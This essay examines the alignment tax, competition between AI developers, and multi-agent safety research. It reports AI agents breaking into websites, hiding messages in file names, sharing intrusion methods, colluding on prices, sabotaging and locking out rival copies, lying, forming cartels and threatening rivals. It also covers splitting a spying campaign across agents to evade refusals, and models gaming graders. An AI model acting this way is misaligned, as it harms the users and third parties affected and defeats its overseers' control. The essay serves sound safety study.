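### When safety pays for itself

Some safety work doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, was key to making the first AI assistants. GPT-6.1 Astra is a more recent example. Few businesses want an agent that breaks into websites to finish a task, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to fix the model even if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

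Anthropic, whose public image depends heavily on safety, earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI earned $6.7 billion. Customers may have rewarded safety, or businesses may simply have preferred Anthropic's products. A comparison between two companies can't show which explanation is right, and Coxon's accusation covered both of them.

A reputation for safety also gives a company an incentive to look careful, which takes less effort than being careful. Customers notice if an assistant deletes their files, but they can't see whether the company monitored a model during training or how strongly it isolated its computers, the precautions that delayed OpenAI's research. Publicising these precautions, as OpenAI did in August, might win back some of the lost ground, but a less scrupulous rival could publish a similar announcement about weaker ones. Independent auditors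 could reveal the difference. Anthropic plans to get outside reviews of its risk reports, and its policy requires one when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment.

Customers also want an agent that keeps trying when something blocks it, but the same persistence leads it to look for ways around restrictions. Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra describes the balance between finishing tasks and avoiding unauthorised behaviour. Safety work helps sales when it removes behaviour that customers dislike, but here it has to limit persistence, which they are paying for.

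### Rules that apply to rivals too

Governments can change the decision by holding every competitor to the same safety measures. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out a licensing requirement. Even so, the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A legal analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

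A 30-day wait is equivalent to a tax of about 12% if effective compute grows fourfold a year. If every American company has to wait, none of them loses ground to another, although foreign rivals gain a month. When the government acts against one company, as it did against Anthropic, only that company loses time, and 30 days can be a good part of its lead. Companies competing for customers therefore have less reason to resist a delay that their competitors share. Government testers might also use the wait to find dangers that a company had missed.

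Laws in California and the European Union also cover the leading developers. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets them. California's law makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. This stops a company from quietly abandoning its promises, but the company writes the framework itself, so it can include an exception for when rivals are careless and still comply.

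Several people inside the companies have asked for stronger rules. Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He promises that OpenAI will hold back on its own when necessary, but he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce policies like its Preparedness Framework as safety standards for every developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of each major reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Anthropic also says in its policy that third parties should ideally judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

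Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the companies might struggle to agree. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help, because it would reward the others for slowing down. But it applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence about all its relevant competitors. If several companies adopted the same rule, they would be in a stag hunt, with each waiting for proof from the others. They would need a way to verify one another's precautions before these promises could have much effect.

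### What a lower cost can't fix

Reducing overhead helps most when developers already know that a safety method works and would use it if its overhead were lower. For example, if researchers cut the overhead of OpenAI's monitors from 20% to 2%, OpenAI would have less reason to switch them off when competition tightened, and other companies would find them easier to adopt.

But OpenAI's largest training run stayed on hold in August because the company wanted more evidence that its models were aligned. Cheaper monitors would have done little to shorten that wait. Better alignment tests might have, and technical research can help develop them, but a company still needs time to run the tests and study the failures. It can also be tempted to accept weaker evidence if a rival is about to release something better. The problem Hubinger describes is harder still. If nobody has a method for aligning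 superintelligence, companies have none to use, however much they are willing to spend.

A shared slowdown would give researchers time to invent such a method. In 2018 Christiano thought a modest increase in research would be much easier to achieve than an equally large change in people's behaviour. He hasn't abandoned that research agenda, but he has since put more effort into coordination, including by becoming head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

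At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right about the timing, an alignment method that takes four years to develop will come too late, even if using it puts developers at no disadvantage, unless they slow down in the meantime.

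## Whether interactions among AI systems entered the agenda

Many agents acted together in the attack on Hugging Face that led OpenAI to slow down in August 2026. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how they used file names as a hidden message board and shared ways of breaking in. One agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". Christiano's definition of alignment covers one AI and one operator, so it leaves out what happens between agents, and the alignment tax measures the cost of aligning one system at a time. The charge that alignment research neglected a multipolar world is strongest on interactions among agents.

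Andrew Critch and David Krueger proposed a wider field in a 2020 research agenda. They wrote about delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems that they have to understand, instruct and control. They sorted the problems by whether one human or several delegate, and whether they delegate to one AI system or several.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One human | A traveller asks an assistant to book a flight | A manager directs a team of coding agents |
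| Several humans | Two firms share an AI that schedules their trucks | A household's agent haggles with a plumber's agent |

The top-left cell covers the problem of one human and one AI system. If there are several humans, somebody has to decide whose wishes count. A person overseeing several AI systems may understand each one and still be surprised by what they do together.

Rivalry between developers has no cell of its own. Two companies racing to build a better assistant are both working in the top-left cell, so researchers can take the race seriously without looking beyond that cell, as most work on the alignment tax did.

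### A disaster without a culprit

Critch took up the bottom-right cell in two essays, in November 2020 and March 2021. The later essay tells several versions of one story. Companies automate their managers to avoid falling behind competitors. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, then automate engineering and other work, until almost nobody has a job. Goods are very cheap, but even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies keep expanding production and gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, until humans die out.

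In another version engineering goes first, and in a third the banks adapt instead of falling behind at once. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more is present in all of them. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches its result whichever agents carry out the steps. He gave the example of a group walking to a restaurant, where persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member to stay away. He thought that changing the rules companies compete under might similarly be easier than fixing or shutting down AI systems one at a time.

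In the comments, Critch explained how this could happen even if each AI mostly did what its board wanted. At first an AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder.

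The meetings work like an alignment tax, except that the companies avoiding it are the AI developers' customers. A developer could do all the work needed to align its system and still sell it to companies that skip the meetings. Critch put the chance that such a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

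### Where the next researcher should go

Critch's essay started a long argument about what researchers should work on. One reader who admired it thought its criticism of the AI safety community was partly undeserved, and pointed to Christiano's ideas for lowering the alignment tax or getting companies to pay it. This is a fair answer to the problem of pressure between companies, since the boards in Critch's story would keep their meetings if doing so didn't put them at a disadvantage. But it doesn't address the boards' failure to reach a bargain, or what their AIs might do to one another.

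Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, didn't see why the stories called for a new kind of alignment research, because they showed ordinary failures of AIs to serve their own users. But she saw two reasons why a multipolar future might need more technical work. Aligned AIs with different users might get stuck in an outcome that all of them would like to escape, and better design might prevent this. They might also have to compete with unaligned AI already in use, so they would have to be safe without being less capable.

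Kosoy's second reason is the competitiveness requirement, which she described as a multipolar problem. In the same comment, she said she suspected that researchers could not meet the requirement in its strictest form, with no loss of capability, and that aligned AIs would therefore need a significant head start. This is close to MIRI's position.

Christiano asked where the aligned companies in the story went wrong. He argued that a company serving its shareholders would automate, trade and invest as hard as any other, and its shareholders could then spend the proceeds on food and water. If an AI kept its board content while drifting away from what the board really wanted, he considered that a central example of misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, noting that 0.9999 is nearly 1 but becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

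Suppose twenty AI systems each put 90% of their weight on how well humans do and 10% on their own resources, with both scored from 0 to 1. (A commenter had suggested a pair of systems with these weights.) Any system can grab resources, which raises its resource score by 0.5 and lowers the human score by 0.05. The grab adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the system's weighted total and subtracts 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so every system grabs and the human score falls to zero. If they put 92% of their weight on humans, none of them would.

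If there are n systems and each grab does 1/n of the damage, the weight on humans has to be more than n/(n + 2), which is about 91% for twenty systems and 99% for two hundred. Better alignment removes the problem, as Christiano would expect. But the required weight rises with the number of systems, and nobody could work it out by testing one system alone.

### How fast careful owners lose ground

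Christiano thought that preserving human values would cost extremely little beyond the cost of aligning one AI with one human, so he thought working on that alignment problem was the easiest way to make progress. To support the claim about cost, he calculated that if owners save 99% of their income on average, an owner who saves only 95%, perhaps to spend more on people, will have lost about half of their share of the world by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

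If wealth grows in proportion to savings, the fall is smaller. An owner who saves a fraction s of income is left with

10,000^(s/0.99 − 1)

times the original share. For s = 0.95 this comes to 0.69, a fall of about 31%. An owner would have to save only about 91.5% to lose half. Another reading of the savings rate, as the part of total wealth an owner keeps each time the economy doubles, gives a fall of 42%.

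The correction supports Christiano's argument that careful owners lose ground very slowly. The owner in his example also ends up with plenty to spend. Its income grows nearly 6,900-fold, so 5% of its final income is about 345 times its entire starting income.

| Savings rate (average 99%) | Share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 25% | 0.1% |

The point holds as long as careful owners can live on a small part of their income. Most people can't do that at first, so a group that started by spending three-quarters of its income would fall far behind before growth made its needs small by comparison. Critch accepted that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but he worried that ruthless companies might quickly pull ahead early on.

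Christiano's example also assumes that both owners earn the same return. Critch's boards drop their meetings to make the company faster, which raises the return. If an owner's wealth grows at nine-tenths of the economy's rate, the owner will have only 40% of their original share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. That would take about 310 years at 3% annual growth, but about 13 if the economy doubled every year. Christiano's point about savings still holds, but his wider conclusion depends on the alignment tax, here the amount by which oversight slows a company.

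He also noted that taxes typically move more than this from high savers to low savers. He thought competition was more likely to do harm through war or insecure property rights.

Critch replied that a more ruthless business culture might win because other cultures would copy it or invest in it, and that its branches in rival countries might cooperate better than the countries themselves. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them, so he saw no reason why competition would favour the first. Critch had suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it, but aligned companies could make the same deal, so Christiano's argument was stronger.

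### Leaving cooperation to the machines

The researcher Carl Shulman argued that solving alignment between one human and one AI would remove most of the danger. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than $54 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest with them, they would learn that the race was about to kill them, and there were few enough of them to make a deal. They were also rich enough to bear a large alignment tax and stay ahead of everyone smaller.

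Shulman doubted that technical research on training many agents together would help much, because aligned systems could do it themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the humans developing AI. Kosoy similarly argued that people could ask an aligned but uncooperative AI to design a cooperative one, and that uncooperative AIs might choose to change themselves if they thought others might do the same.

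Another commenter described a war that these arguments might not prevent. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are good at many things but bad at bargaining. Each system honestly advises that a hair-trigger threat is the best deterrent. Something sets off the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for anybody to stop. Shulman thought that systems powerful enough for this would be able to forecast the danger, and that leaders were unlikely to hand over control so completely to systems that couldn't. The commenter answered that leaders might see an AI excel elsewhere, assume it was good at bargaining too, and hand over control before it was.

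Critch agreed that cheaper alignment would make the boards' choice less tempting. But he thought one more "deep-thinking" researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries bargain, because big technology companies already wanted AI that did what they asked. Christiano took the opposite view because few people were working on alignment yet, early work could have a large effect on a field that would later grow, and AI might improve too quickly for anybody to solve the problem at the last minute. He also expected customers to be fairly happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, so the market might not demand enough alignment.

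Rohin Shah and Critch did not persuade each other. Shah leaned towards alignment but thought the difference mattered less than which subject a researcher found more interesting, and Critch strongly agreed on that point. Critch said he was trying to change a situation in which almost everyone who worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation.

### What the counts show

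*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put 31 under improving human feedback, 19 under interpretability and none under multi-agent safety.

The count of zero exaggerates the neglect. Delaney and colleagues gave each paper only one category and searched partly by words in the title. They missed DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests of how agents cooperate in groups, and they say that DeepMind had done other relevant work. Their figures are also noisy. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind commented under Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), which shared the study, that the study had missed about half of the company's interpretability output. Research on controlling AI that may be misaligned also had a count of zero, but by 2025 all three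 companies had people working on it.

A year later, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covered universities, non-profits and independent researchers as well as companies, and estimated how many people worked full-time on many of its topics.

| Research topic | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models by training on their outputs | More than 500 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 10–50 |
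| Tools for aligning several AIs | 10–15 |
| Theory for aligning several AIs | 10 |
| Mathematical explanations of networks | 1–10 |

The two multi-agent topics had at most 25 people between them, about a twentieth as many as the first group, and probably fewer because several names appear under both. The first group includes the people who turn raw models into products, and much of its size therefore reflects what companies sell. The multi-agent topics were not especially small compared with other research that doesn't help to sell a product. They had more staff than the mathematical work that Christiano's Alignment Research Center pursues, and Arb Research lists 24 pieces of work under them and 6 under debate.

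The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so these figures are all imprecise. According to the review's companion page, *Methodology*, "Multi-agent First" was a new heading that year. The review also grew from about 300 links to 800, partly because the reviewers looked harder. The new heading therefore doesn't prove that the subject had grown as quickly.

Official guidance now covers interactions among AI systems too. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes multi-agent stability as one of its ten principles, though its inclusion doesn't show how many people work on it.

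### Research on many systems

Allan Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers set out an agenda for cooperative AI in 2020. Delaney and colleagues summarise it as covering cooperation between AI systems, between AI and people, and between people with the help of AI. Critch welcomed the agenda but noted that Dafoe's co-authors came from multi-agent learning, and that Joel Leibo, whom he singled out, wasn't on DeepMind's safety team. Researchers were studying interaction, but mostly outside the teams that worked on prosaic alignment.

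In 2025 Lewis Hammond and colleagues published a long report on the risks of interactions among AI systems. Anderson quotes its warning about dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Later that year Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for spying by splitting the campaign into jobs that looked harmless and giving them to separate Claude agents, leaving no single agent with enough of the plan to refuse.

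Other researchers asked whether having many AI systems could make people safer. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user who can consult several AIs, none of which wants quite what the user wants. The user does well if some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's own. In symbols, with u for the user's goal and U₁ to Uₖ for the AIs' goals, there must be weights w and a constant c such that

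|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world, where ε is a small error.

In one of their examples, a doctor consults three AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company that makes one drug. Each AI values the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Whichever drug the doctor chooses, exactly one AI gets the bonus, so the average of the AIs' goals is the patient's health plus 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 leaves exactly the doctor's own goal. If a fourth company makes a drug but sponsors no AI, the average includes the extra 0.1 for every drug except that one, and subtracting the best constant, 0.05, still leaves an error of 0.05.

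Collina and colleagues prove three results about this game's equilibria, where each provider has chosen how its AI will converse and none can gain by changing its choice alone. If a perfectly aligned AI could have led the user to the best action, the user does as well as they would with that AI. If the user follows simple rules and sometimes makes mistakes, they do nearly as well, provided that a perfectly aligned AI could have taught them roughly how good each action was. If the user tests all the AIs and then picks one, competition to be picked lets the user do nearly as well without any further assumption about what each side knows.

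They also made 100 versions of a prompt and had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using each version. The best weighted combination of them matched the original prompt's judgements substantially better than any single version did.

This is almost the reverse of the argument for the alignment tax. Christiano feared that competition would reward developers who skipped alignment, whereas here competition gives users some of the benefits of alignment even though nobody has achieved it. The theorems protect only the user, not other people whom the user's choices might harm. They also require the AIs' faults to differ, because averaging cannot correct a bias they all share. Finally, they assume that each provider acts alone, so they do not cover agreements among providers.

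### What groups of agents did in 2026

Experiments at Anthropic give reason to doubt both assumptions. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market in which three to eight Claude agents were given the same wholesale price and each told to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Agents built on the same model also made the same choices. In one experiment, 18 out of 30 gave their branch of a shared program the same name.

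The pricing agents were doing what their owners had asked, and the owners profit from the collusion at their customers' expense. Shulman's argument assumed that leaders would stop a disaster that was about to kill them. It does not cover this case, because an honest adviser would have no reason to warn the owners that they were in danger.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether capable agents settle conflicts by themselves. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. Some locked the others out of the computer or ran scripts that kept killing their work. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, a much stronger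 model, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

That result supports Shulman's view, since the strongest model was very good at making peace. But Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and settled afterwards, which might be too late if the first move did permanent damage. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them. This is a sensible way to end a fight over a program, but a government might not want its AI to settle a territorial dispute that way.

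When Anthropic split the facts needed for a decision among four agents, groups of Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The researchers concluded that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. Mythos 5's better results suggest that intelligence helps, though perhaps not soon enough. None of these models was perfectly aligned, so we can't infer from the results what Shulman's superintelligent advisers would do. But the results do show that people are already using agents that are much worse at working together than alone.

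### A prediction that few people tested

Christiano, Shulman and Kosoy deliberately gave interaction among AI systems a low priority, and they defended that choice in public against a critic who knew the subject well. Christiano's reasons had partly to do with competition among developers. He believed that the alignment tax was the main thing holding careful owners back, so he thought reducing it was more useful than studying how their systems would bargain.

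Their argument depends on a prediction that aligned systems will be good at cooperating by the time it matters, or able to design others that are. A company that relied on this would want to check it before selling agents that work in groups. Anderson looked at system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. By late August 2026 he had found only two kinds of multi-agent test in them: basic tests of ability for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between AI-run vending businesses. In that contest Claude had lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic blamed training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out of Opus 4.8.

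The companies' neglect therefore seems less like a reasoned decision than a result of the incentives Delaney and colleagues describe. If one company's AI causes harm, everyone knows whom to blame, but if the harm comes from several companies' AIs interacting, each company can blame the others. Regulators also have trouble assigning blame in such cases. Research on how different companies' systems interact may also require the companies to work together, which can raise antitrust concerns and expose trade secrets. Competition gives a company a reason to reduce its own alignment tax, but makes joint research harder.

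Companies have a reason to make agents cooperate, because customers want teams of agents that can finish large jobs. OpenAI has trained agents to take orders from other agents, and Anderson reports that the company believes this training played an important part in the Hugging Face attack by making agents defer to one another. Shulman and Kosoy expected people to align individual systems first and then get their help with cooperation. Companies have instead started training agents to work together while still struggling to align them individually.
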